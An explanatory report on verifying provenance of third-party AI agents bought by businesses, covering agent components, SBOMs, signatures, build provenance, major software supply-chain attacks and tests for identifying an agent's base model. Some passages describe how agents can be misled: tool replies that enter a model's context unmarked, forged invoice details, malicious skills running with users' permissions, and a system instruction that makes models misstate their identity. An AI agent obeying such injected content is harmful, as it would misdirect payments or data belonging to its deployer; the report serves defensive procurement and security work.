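# Provenance and Trust for Third-Party AI Agents in Enterprise Workflows

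## What is a third-party AI agent, and what does its buyer not see?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or editing a file. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists four features of such a system: it takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of its state over several turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its surroundings through software tools or messages to other agents. A third-party agent comes wholly or partly from a company other than the one using it. The supplier is the company that sells or publishes the agent, and the deployer, or buyer, is the organisation that uses it. Businesses use third-party agents for invoicing, customer support, programming and record-keeping, which require access to mailboxes,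 databases and code. Buyers therefore have good reason to ask about an agent's provenance, meaning the record of where each component came from and how its maker produced it, but most can see very little of that record.

Estimates of how common agents are vary widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of the respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives a far lower estimate. DSIT commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses of five or more employees in early 2025 and found that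 16% used any AI. Of those, 7% used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. The estimates differ partly because most businesses are small and partly because DSIT's survey was earlier. Neither survey separates bought agents from those built in-house, though DSIT found little in-house development of AI in general.

### The parts of an agent

For example, a wholesaler might buy an agent to handle its invoices. The supplier hosts the agent on its own machines and says the agent runs on a named open-weight model (one whose numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download) that the supplier has fine-tuned on past invoices. The wholesaler connects the agent to the mailbox where invoices arrive, to its database of vendors, and to an outside service that looks up bank details. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a vendor, checks the account number and marks the invoice as ready to pay.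 If the agent accepts a forged change of bank details, the payment goes to a criminal.

The wholesaler is a hypothetical example, but real firms use AI for this kind of work. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) mentions one firm in its region that uses AI for accounts payable and receivable, with a person overseeing it.

At the centre of the agent is the base model, the general-purpose language model that interprets the invoice and works out the next step. Few companies make one. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that almost all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran models of their own. So the supplier of an agent is usually itself a customer for the most important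 component, and may know little more about it than the buyer does. (The index leaves out single-purpose products, so an invoice agent would not have qualified; its counts describe large general platforms.)

Fine-tuning means training the base model further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. The agent's supplier may do this itself or start from a version that someone else has fine-tuned and published. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the agent's software puts before every task, such as a rule that any new bank account needs a second check. The supplier normally writes it, but on platforms for building agents the buyer writes some of it too. For example, users of HubSpot's Breeze, one of the agents in the index, fill in fields in a ready-made prompt. Rewording a system prompt takes minutes and does not change the model's weights.

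Tools are the functions an agent can call, and connectors are ready-made links to particular products, such as a mail system. The model only produces text. To use the lookup service, it writes a structured request with the tool's name and the account number. Ordinary software then sends the request and adds the reply to the text the model reads next. Chu points out that such replies usually go in without any mark of how far to trust them, so a false answer from the lookup service would sit alongside the supplier's own instructions with nothing in the format to distinguish it. Tools come from the agent's supplier, the maker of the product they connect to, or unrelated publishers. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling external tools.

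Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that add an ability to an agent, and many come from public marketplaces. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) compares them with ordinary open-source libraries. A malicious skill often has much more access than a malicious library, which gets whatever access its host program has, because the skill runs inside an agent that already holds the user's permissions for email, files and internal systems.

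Memory is the information an agent stores during one task and retrieves in a later one, such as a note that a certain vendor always invoices in euros. It accumulates after the purchase, from the buyer's own work and from messages strangers send to the mailbox, so no inspection before the sale can cover it. Hosting is the machines and surrounding software on which the agent runs. Here the supplier provides it, quite possibly on rented cloud servers. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens the agent uses to open the mailbox and write to the vendor database. The buyer issues them and can restrict or revoke them.

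Even this modest agent may depend on the publisher of the open-weight model, the agent's supplier, a cloud provider, the lookup service and the makers of the mail and database software. The wholesaler chose some of these companies but has never heard of others. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on an enterprise platform as a joint product of the platform and the business user, in which neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. The business user cannot inspect the model, and the platform cannot foresee every way the agent will be used.

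### Three ways of buying

How much of this a buyer can examine depends mostly on how the agent reaches it.

| How the agent arrives | What the buyer holds | What the buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer downloads the software and weights and runs them itself | Files | Fingerprint them, scan them, keep one version unchanged |
| The supplier hosts the agent and the buyer connects to it | An interface, some settings, whatever logs the supplier provides | Send test cases and compare the answers over time |
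| The agent appears inside a product the company already uses | A screen, perhaps with an off switch | Watch the results and ask the vendor |

A buyer who holds an agent's files is in the strongest position, but even that buyer can't read the training data off a large model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Few well-known products put buyers in this position. In Staufer and colleagues' index, 23 of the 30 agents are entirely closed. The remaining seven publish the framework around the model, which is different from publishing the weights. Two of these are OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anyone can read the code that runs their tools, but the models that normally drive them stay on the companies' servers, and buyers reach those models only through an interface.

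With a hosted agent, the buyer sends in work and gets results back. The supplier can change the model, the system prompt or the tools behind the interface, and the buyer may notice only if the answers change. Some suppliers let customers choose the model, and nine of the 30 agents support a choice across several providers. Breeze selects a model automatically, from OpenAI's models only. The wholesaler's agent is hosted and has an open-weight base model. Anyone can download the published model, but that does not let the wholesaler inspect the one running on the supplier's machines, which may be different.

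An agent added to a product that a company already uses may never have gone through a purchase. The US Government Accountability Office's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) distinguishes cases in which federal agencies awarded new contracts to get AI from cases in which industry introduced it. Slack Code, which Salesforce launched in August 2026, is a commercial example. A user tags the coding agent in a chat, and it reads the conversation, writes code and submits the change for review. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) argues from this case that such agents arrive without the company choosing them, while most security controls assume it made that choice. The article promotes Reco, a security vendor that sells a remedy, but the Slack example supports the argument without any of Reco's figures. Slack's administrators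 can govern the agent through the permissions they already manage, but they set those permissions with human colleagues in mind.

A buyer's own records of embedded AI can contain very little detail. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* has four columns: the use, whether the agency has it, the name of the commercial product, and the approximate number of users. For sorting incoming email, it lists "M365 Copilot" with between 1 and 100 users. Sorting email and drafting documents are modest uses, closer to an assistant's work than an agent's, and the inventory was never meant as a security document. But a company that had to reconstruct which AI handled its email last spring would need at least the model and its version, as well as the product name.

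In all three arrangements, the logs of the buyer's own systems give it one source of evidence that does not depend on the supplier. The wholesaler's database can record every change made under the agent's credentials, no matter what software is using them.

### Hashes and signatures

Anyone who does have a file can check it with two long-established tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different string. If the buyer computes the same hash that the publisher posted, they both have the same file. But an intruder who can replace the file on a website can often replace the posted hash too. Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher keeps a private key secret and shares a matching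 public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches both the file and the key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone who controls the private key signed that exact file. It doesn't show that the key holder was careful or honest, and anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

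Agents can also sign their messages. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends to a website, so the site can confirm where the request came from, but the signature doesn't show which model wrote the request. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent among the 30 they studied that signs its requests.

The wholesaler's difficulty comes earlier, because it doesn't have the weights file. If the supplier emails it the 64-character hash of the weights, the wholesaler can't compute a second hash to compare. The hash of the published base model wouldn't help either, since fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, unless the supplier keeps its changes in a separate add-on file, as some methods allow.

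### Four kinds of claim

"Our agent runs securely on a fine-tuned open model" sounds like one assurance. It mixes claims that need different evidence:

- Contents: what is in the agent. The supplier names a base model, a dataset of past invoices and a set of connectors. The usual evidence is a list, such as a software bill of materials (SBOM) or its extension to models and datasets, the AI bill of materials (AIBOM).
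- Integrity: whether anyone has altered a component since a known point, say the day the supplier approved the weights. Hashes and signatures are the evidence here.
- Making: how the component came to be. For software, this can be build provenance, a signed record of which source and which build system produced a file. For a model it would be a record of the training.
- Behaviour: what the agent does when an invoice arrives, including an invoice that someone has written to mislead it. Evidence comes from tests and from watching the agent at work.

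Proof of where software came from does not show that it is safe to run. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, within six minutes. According to Badlani and Bansal, the maintainers had two-factor login switched on and the attackers stole no credentials. The attackers combined three weaknesses in the project's automated build set-up on GitHub to make its legitimate build system publish their code. The malicious packages therefore came with valid, signed build provenance. A provenance check would have correctly passed because the named system had built the files, but a developer would have been wrong to conclude from this that they were safe to run.

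A buyer also can't reliably infer an agent's contents from its behaviour. Suppose the wholesaler runs 500 old invoices through the agent and it handles every one correctly. This is decent evidence of how the agent behaves on ordinary invoices, but weak evidence that it contains the model the supplier named, since plenty of models can read an invoice and the supplier could have substituted a cheaper one.

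Chu proves a related point formally. He or she divides an agent into layers, including the model, the memory, the tools and the installed packages, and shows that a check that reads only one layer does not help detect an attack whose payload lies entirely in another. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the attack leaves no trace where the check looks, the check returns the same result with or without the attack. Real attacks often cross several layers and may leave traces in more than one, but the proposition is still a good reason to ask what any assurance examined. Even a thorough scan of the invoice agent's weights would not detect that the bank-details service had begun to return a criminal's account number.

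The wholesaler can currently check the agent's behaviour by testing it and by reading the wholesaler's own database logs. But the wholesaler has to take the supplier's word for what the agent contains, whether it has been altered and how it was made.

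## Which software supply-chain failures would SBOMs and signed build records have caught?

Buyers of ordinary software have long had much the same problem as the invoice wholesaler. The software industry has a control for each part of it: SBOMs list a product's contents, code signing verifies its integrity, and build provenance records how the supplier made it. Several large supply-chain failures in conventional software since 2020 offer a fair test of these controls.

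### What an SBOM contains

Most modern programs consist largely of open-source packages. Developers list the packages they want in a file called a manifest. Those packages need others in turn, and programmers call these indirect ones transitive dependencies. When a package manager installs all of these, it can write a lockfile, which gives the exact version of each package. An SBOM tool typically reads these files and converts them into one of two standard formats, SPDX or CycloneDX.

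*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of an SBOM for deepface, an open-source face-recognition project. One entry gives a package's name (facenet-pytorch), author, version (2.5.3) and licence (MIT). It also gives a package URL, or PURL, "pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3", which combines the public registry that hosts the package with the name and version. A full SBOM also records which components depend on which. If a flaw turns up in a package that nobody at the company has heard of, this dependency graph shows which product brought it in and therefore which supplier has to update.

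The current baseline for these fields is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published on 29 July 2026 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries. Eight of its 17 fields describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and dependency relationships. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the author's digital signature, the tool that generated it, and whether the author ran that tool before, during or after the build.

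The new baseline covers every component, however deep, whereas the 2021 version covered only top-level dependencies. When an SBOM's author marks a field as missing (a "known unknown"), the author now has to state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld. A buyer may treat an SBOM that withholds essential data as incomplete. None of this is binding in itself, and the US government has withdrawn its general demand for supplier statements about software security. In the EU, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap*, the Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs mandatory from December 2027.

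An SBOM helps with security when software compares it with a list of known flaws. A reported flaw in a published program normally receives a public number, and the US National Vulnerability Database records which products and versions it affects. The buyer's software looks up each SBOM entry by its identifier, checks whether the version falls in the affected range, and reports any match. The supplier can then state in an advisory whether the flaw affects its product, since a program may contain a flawed library without calling the flawed part.

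The lookup is fragile because the database and the SBOM often identify the same component differently. *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Data Normalization* (Chase, Coley and Zuk, 2026) draws on interviews with medical device makers and tool vendors, conducted for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The National Vulnerability Database uses identifiers called CPEs, and a component typically gets one only after somebody has found a vulnerability in it. An SBOM written before then may identify the component only by a PURL, or by an unofficial CPE that the SBOM's author made up. Someone then has to translate between the identifiers when speed matters most. Version numbers are also hard to match because many projects follow no strict numbering scheme, and some tool vendors have had to write separate matching rules for different components.

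### Signing and build records

Code signing adds a verified name to the digital signature. A certificate authority checks a software company's identity and issues a certificate that ties the company's name to its public key. The company signs each release, and the customer's operating system checks the signature and displays the company's name. The check catches changes made after signing, but not those made before.

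Build provenance records cover that earlier stage, in which a build system compiles or packages source code into the file that customers install. Many projects write these records in the format of the in-toto framework. Each record contains the file's hash, the source repository and revision, and the identity of the build system, which signs the record. The customer's software computes the hash of the file it received, finds the matching record and checks the signature. It should then compare the repository and build system with the ones it expects, because an attacker can easily obtain a valid record for their own malicious project. A project owner can also use in-toto to sign a list of the steps every release must go through and who may carry out each one. Customers can then check that the output of each step matches the input of the next.

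How far to trust such a record depends on how well the build system protects itself. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google started, grades this in levels:

- Level 1: a provenance record exists, but it may be unsigned and easy to forge.
- Level 2: a hosted build platform generates the record and signs it.
- Level 3: the platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the code it is building.

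A project with malicious source code can still reach the highest of these build levels, because they cover only what happens after the source is written.

Signing keys are a weak point because they can be lost or stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, largely removes the need to keep one. A build job proves its identity to Sigstore with a short-lived token and receives a certificate that is valid for minutes. It signs the file with a temporary private key, then discards the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log whose entries are cryptographically linked, so nobody can quietly delete or rewrite one. Maintainers can check the log for signatures in their project's name that they did not make. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, uses Sigstore for its provenance records.

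### Four failures

In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that attackers had planted a backdoor in Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. They had put a program on SolarWinds' build server that replaced one source file with an altered copy while Orion compiled, then restored the original. Developers who looked at the source code saw nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the backdoored build as usual.

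An SBOM would have looked normal because the attackers hid their code inside SolarWinds' own component rather than adding a new one. After the disclosure, customers mainly needed to know whether they ran Orion and which version, which they could learn from an ordinary list of installed products. Basic build provenance would also have missed the attack, since the compromised server would have signed a record naming the correct source revision. Starting every build on a fresh, isolated machine would have made it harder for the attackers' program to persist. Building the same source on two separate systems and comparing the results could have exposed the tampering, and SolarWinds adopted parallel builds after the attack. This comparison is simple only when a build produces identical files each time, and many builds do not.

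Of the four failures, Log4Shell is the best case for SBOMs. It involved no tampering, only a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write logs. In December 2021 the library's maintainers disclosed that many versions, going back to 2013, would fetch and run code from an outside server if they logged a certain kind of text. An attacker could sometimes trigger this by typing the text into a web form. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) puts the library in more than 10 million software projects, though it takes this figure from a secondary source. Signatures and build records would not have caught the flaw, because the affected files were genuine. Companies struggled to find the copies, which were often several levels down in products from other suppliers. A company with accurate SBOMs could have searched them for Log4j, while others scanned their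 disks and waited for suppliers to reply.

XZ Utils is a set of compression programs that comes with nearly every Linux system. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work since 2021 and gradually gained permission to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the backdoor, which would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. These versions had reached the test editions of several Linux distributions but not yet the stable editions that most servers run.

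Jia Tan signed those releases, and the signatures were valid because the trusted maintainer was the attacker. Build provenance might have helped a little. The payload was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but a script needed to activate it was only in the release archive that people downloaded. A record tying the archive to an automated build from the repository would have ruled out that extra script. Jia Tan could still have put the script in the repository, where other developers would have had a better chance of noticing it. An SBOM would have helped afterwards to find machines with the two bad versions.

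Shai-Hulud is a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that infects npm packages. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, October 2026) describes the cycle. A developer installs a poisoned package, whose code searches the machine for passwords and access tokens. If it finds credentials for publishing to npm, it uses them to release poisoned versions of every package they give access to, and other developers install those. The first wave, in September 2025, compromised about 180 packages, according to Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported a second wave, uploaded between 21 and 23 November, which ran its code before installation had finished. CyberScoop reported that this wave hit almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in less than 24 hours.

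npm signs the packages it distributes, so its signatures covered the worm's versions too. Build provenance could have stopped some of the 2025 infections. The worm published with stolen credentials from wherever it happened to be running, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance to May 2026. Where a package normally came with a provenance record, a poisoned version without one should therefore have looked suspicious. But an installer would have had to refuse it, and npm does not do so by default.

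The May 2026 attack on TanStack's packages removed even that advantage, because the malicious versions had valid provenance records. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers poisoned a cache, a store of files that one build saves for later builds to reuse. When TanStack's release job loaded the cache, the attackers' code read the job's memory and stole the short-lived token that identified the job to npm and Sigstore, so the attackers did not need the maintainers' own credentials. The code then published to npm directly, skipping the project's own conditions for a release. SLSA concedes that the valid provenance records did not protect anyone. SLSA's third level requires that one build cannot poison another's cache, so the attack is better evidence against build systems without that protection than against SLSA as a whole.

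The worm soon spread beyond TanStack. The internet company Akamai reported infected packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and OpenSearch, and found that the worm's source code appeared publicly on GitHub the next day. A variant called ChainDrop followed in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) counted over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave the much higher number in its title. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September the security company Aikido found a Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. npm's scanning had missed the payload even though it was already documented.

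| Failure | SBOM | Code signing | Build provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Slightly faster response | Nothing | Nothing from the compromised server; a second, independent build might have prevented it |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Much faster response | Nothing | Nothing |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Faster response | Nothing | Might have made the backdoor harder to hide |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Faster response | Nothing | Might have prevented some infections, if installers had required it |
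| TanStack, May 2026 | Faster response | Nothing | Nothing |

Code signing is more effective than this table suggests. It stops attackers who alter a file between the supplier and the customer, and attacks that fail at that point rarely become well known. The failures in the table happened partly because attackers targeted parts of the supply chain that a signature doesn't cover.

### Why an inventory helps late

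An SBOM can help identify vulnerable software only after someone has found the flaw by other means and published the affected versions. In 2020, complete SBOMs would have listed Log4j in thousands of products, but no database would have flagged it because nobody had reported the flaw. The same was true of XZ 5.6.0 in the weeks before Freund discovered the backdoor.

How much an SBOM helps therefore depends on how long after disclosure the harm occurs. Companies spent weeks and months patching Log4j, so finding it a few days earlier helped a lot. Shai-Hulud stole credentials within moments of installation. An SBOM could help a company work out which passwords and tokens to replace, but only after they had been stolen.

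Before signing a contract, a company can compare a product's SBOM with the database and refuse the product if it contains components with known, unpatched flaws. This protects the buyer only from problems that have already been reported, and none of the four failures had been reported on its first day.

A company can also use an SBOM to determine that it doesn't need to act. CISA expects recipients to be able to conclude that a vulnerability does not affect them if the vulnerable component is not listed. This would be very valuable during an emergency like Log4Shell. But ruling out a vulnerability is much more demanding than finding a match, because one missing entry can make the conclusion wrong.

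### How complete SBOMs are in practice

Measurements suggest that recipients still can't expect SBOM data to be accurate, at least when it comes from the free tools that researchers usually test. CISA argues that they can, because the data has improved so much since 2021. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular projects and scored how far the tools agreed on which packages each project contained. They repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools.

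| Language | Agreement between tools, 2024 | Agreement between tools, 2025 | Agreement of a tool with its own older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 7.84% | 6.77% | 51.62% |
| Java | 12.77% | 8.70% | 52.61% |
| Python | 10.09% | 8.42% | 46.96% |

The averages make the best tools look somewhat worse than they are. They include ScanCode, which found none of the expected packages when Wang and colleagues checked the tools against 100 Python projects with known contents. The most consistent pair, Syft and cdxgen, agreed on 63.9% of packages in Java. But a buyer who receives SBOMs from 20 suppliers can't choose which tool each supplier uses, and a supplier that updates its tool may send a very different list for the same software.

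The Python test set shows which tools are wrong, which their disagreement alone does not. GitHub's gh-sbom found the highest share of real dependencies, 58.5%, but gave usable results for only 36 of the projects. cdxgen gave usable results for 98 and found 43%. The low shares are partly due to the projects themselves, since almost three-quarters of the dependencies in the test set had no stated version.

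Prado and colleagues investigated why the tools differ. They generated a fresh lockfile for each of more than 3,000 JavaScript and Rust projects and used it as the correct answer. On JavaScript, cdxgen reported 98.72% of the packages, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. Most of this gap arises because Syft and Trivy generally leave out development dependencies, the packages that programmers use for testing and building but do not ship to customers. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 used only in development. A buyer who wants to know what is in the finished product may well prefer the shorter list. But Shai-Hulud attacks the machines on which developers install packages, so checking for exposure to it requires the longer list. The SBOM standards don't settle which dependencies an SBOM should include.

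Some of the differences are plain errors. cdxgen skips any folder named "examples", and Trivy sometimes removes a development package but leaves that package's dependencies on the list, as if the product used them directly. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. None of the three tools ever filled in a component's supplier, which matters for a third-party product and which the 2021 baseline already required.

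Software installed without a package manager is even harder to list. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 images on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software bundles. About half contained manually installed packages, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations. It also cites a study in which nine scanners reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Naiakshina, 2026) describes the different ways a component can enter a program and reports that no tested generator covered all of them. The gaps can also be deliberate. One study in the review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) found that attackers could manipulate an SBOM's contents by exploiting differences in how tools read project files.

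In 2024 Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute asked several participants to produce SBOMs for the same set of products, and the results often differed greatly, even in the number of components listed. Yet Chase and colleagues write that few of the medical device makers MITRE interviewed reported problems with inconsistent data. MITRE suggests that many may rely on a single tool, and so see no conflicting results, or may have only just started working with SBOMs. Larger third-party vendors told MITRE that they face such problems regularly. If MITRE is right, a company could use SBOMs for some time without noticing how unreliable they are.

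In both large tests, outsiders ran the tools on source code. A supplier that generates the SBOM during its own build can see what goes into the product and should get better results, so a buyer ought to check the field in the 2026 baseline that records when the author generated the list. The author's signature on an SBOM doesn't show that the list is complete, and CISA's baseline doesn't cover methods for checking accuracy and completeness.

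### What carries over to models

Much of an agent is ordinary software, including its connectors and the program that runs its tools, and all of these controls apply to it unchanged. Two of their assumptions also hold for an open-weight model. Its publisher usually gives each release a name and version, and a weights file stays the same until someone replaces it. An SBOM entry can therefore record the model's producer, version and hash, and the publisher can sign the weights like any other file. The controls fit hosted products less well, including the wholesaler's invoice agent. CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both suppliers and customers.

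The assumption of readable source does not carry over to AI models. Freund traced a half-second delay to particular code in XZ, and other engineers could read that code and confirm what it did. Analysts of the SolarWinds attack had only the compiled program, but they could still work out its instructions. A model's weights contain no such instructions, so an investigator who suspects that the invoice agent favours a certain bank account can't open the weights file and find the line responsible.

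Models also lack the kind of vulnerability database that made SBOMs useful for Log4Shell. The National Vulnerability Database covers flaws in the programs that run models, but no comparably broad catalogue lists harmful behaviour in the weights themselves by version. Such a catalogue would be hard to build because a model may misbehave on one wording of a request and not on another, whereas a version of Log4j either had the flawed function or did not, and its maintainers could release one without it. Fine-tuning may also weaken an inherited fault or leave it in place, so knowing that the wholesaler's agent is built on a faulty base model wouldn't show whether the agent has the same fault.

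In the deepface example, a normal SBOM entry for facenet-pytorch covers the package's code but not its pretrained face-recognition weights, which the package downloads when a program first requests them. The entry identifies the code as version 2.5.3, which a buyer can look up in a database. It has no hash for the weights, and even if it did, the buyer would have no comparable database to look it up in.

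## Can a buyer tell which base model an agent runs on?

The wholesaler's supplier has named an open-weight base model. If the wholesaler could confirm this, it would know which licence and published test results apply, and which known weaknesses the agent may have inherited. Buyers can usually check such a claim if they hold the weights, but those who see only the agent's replies have much weaker methods, most of which need access that a finished agent doesn't give.

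### Why the name may be wrong or missing

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named to the customer. The obvious motive is to save money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a provider that sells access to a Llama model with 405 billion parameters but answers with the 70-billion version. A subtler way to save money is to quantise the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. A provider may also substitute models for operational convenience, such as by sending requests to a less busy model at peak times.

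Names also go out of date when a provider updates a hosted model without announcing it. Some products, such as HubSpot's Breeze, choose between several models for each request, so no single name would be right. An agent's supplier may also buy model access from a reseller that does not disclose where it sends requests, and so may unknowingly pass on a false name.

A model's name can also be accurate without telling the buyer which base model it was built on. In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a widely used coding agent, launched a model called Composer 2. According to VentureBeat, the launch announcement did not mention Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but within hours a developer found a Kimi identifier in Cursor's network traffic. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor then confirmed it had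 built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and explains that Cursor compared candidates on its own codebase, on coding knowledge and on how well they kept track of state, and also considered how efficiently they would run.

Customers who chose Composer 2 got Composer 2, so this was not model substitution. Cursor had also changed the base model substantially. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. But a company with a rule about where its models come from could not have applied it on launch day. (Such rules matter commercially. Cursor may now drop Chinese models over geopolitical risk, as Constantin reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026).) The base model came to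 light through a leftover identifier, which a more careful supplier would have removed.

### Checking the weights

A buyer who has the weights can start by comparing their hash with the one the model's publisher posted. A match identifies the model, but a mismatch is much harder to interpret, because quantising the model or just saving the same weights in another format changes the hash as completely as swapping in an unrelated model.

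Documentation often doesn't identify the base model. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent.

Lineage tests can help by comparing two models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Training starts from random weights, so two models that different teams train from scratch end up with unrelated weights, even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model's weights should be far closer to its parent's than chance would allow.

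*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to calculate how likely two unrelated models are to look similar by chance. The units inside a model's layers can be reordered without changing what the model computes, and if two models are independent, every order is equally likely. The tester can therefore shuffle one model's units many times and compare each shuffled copy with the other model. If the unshuffled original is far more similar to the other model than almost all of the shuffled copies are, that is strong evidence against independence. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a match at least that close if the models were unrelated.

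The experiment covered 21 models with the Llama 2 design, 12 of them fine-tuned from Llama 2 and nine trained independently. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the fine-tuned models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 37.5% of the amount used for Llama 2. Composer 2 is a much more extreme case because Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the training of its base model, Kimi. Computing is an imperfect measure of how much the weights changed, but the Llemma result doesn't show that a lineage test would still recognise Kimi in Composer 2.

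*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) addresses a harder case, distillation, in which a company trains a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. The new model behaves like the old one without inheriting its weights. The paper's test scored every true descendant in its benchmarks higher than every independent or distilled model, even when the descendant had been quantised or had some of its weights removed. However, the benchmarks used small models. In a separate check on public Llama 2 models, the test correctly identified three related models and seven unrelated ones. The seven correct rejections are encouraging, but the sample is too small to show much about the rate of false alarms. A test that wrongly matched a third of unrelated models would still get all seven right about 6% of the time.

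False alarms matter because a lineage claim can amount to an accusation of copying. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error a lineage tool can make, so its own tool uses cautious thresholds and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. The paper also cites the public dispute over Reflection-70B, which its makers marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tuned model. Outsiders settled the dispute by comparing the model's weights with those of other models, which showed that the claims did not hold up.

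Buyers can use Cisco's Model Provenance Kit instead of building these tests themselves. It compares two models' descriptive data, weights and tokenizers (the parts that split text into tokens). It can also compare one model with a database of about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers, according to TechInformed. The database covers the most likely base models, but a search can't identify one that isn't in it.

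### Checking the replies

None of this is possible with a hosted model, which customers reach through an API that accepts a request and returns text. The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues tried this on several open-weight models, which usually gave the right family, such as Gemma, but gave the right size or precision less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add an instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which made the tested models misidentify themselves most of the time.

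Standard benchmarks are not much better at revealing a substituted model. Quantised models scored nearly the same as the originals, and a provider could recognise well-known questions and send only those to the genuine model. An auditor also can't rely on running the claimed model locally and looking for identical answers. Cai and colleagues set two models to pick the likeliest token every time, which should remove all randomness. Across 100 questions, the replies from API services never exactly matched those generated locally, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

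Auditors therefore compare many replies statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that uses two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the API. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which both have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, a reply should be about as similar to replies in the other set as to replies in its own. The test statistic is the average similarity within the first set, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. To see how large the statistic can be by chance, the auditor mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates it for each split.

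A test's power is how often it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models whose provider had added a hidden watermark to the text. Complete swaps were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap in every trial, except swaps between Llama models, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

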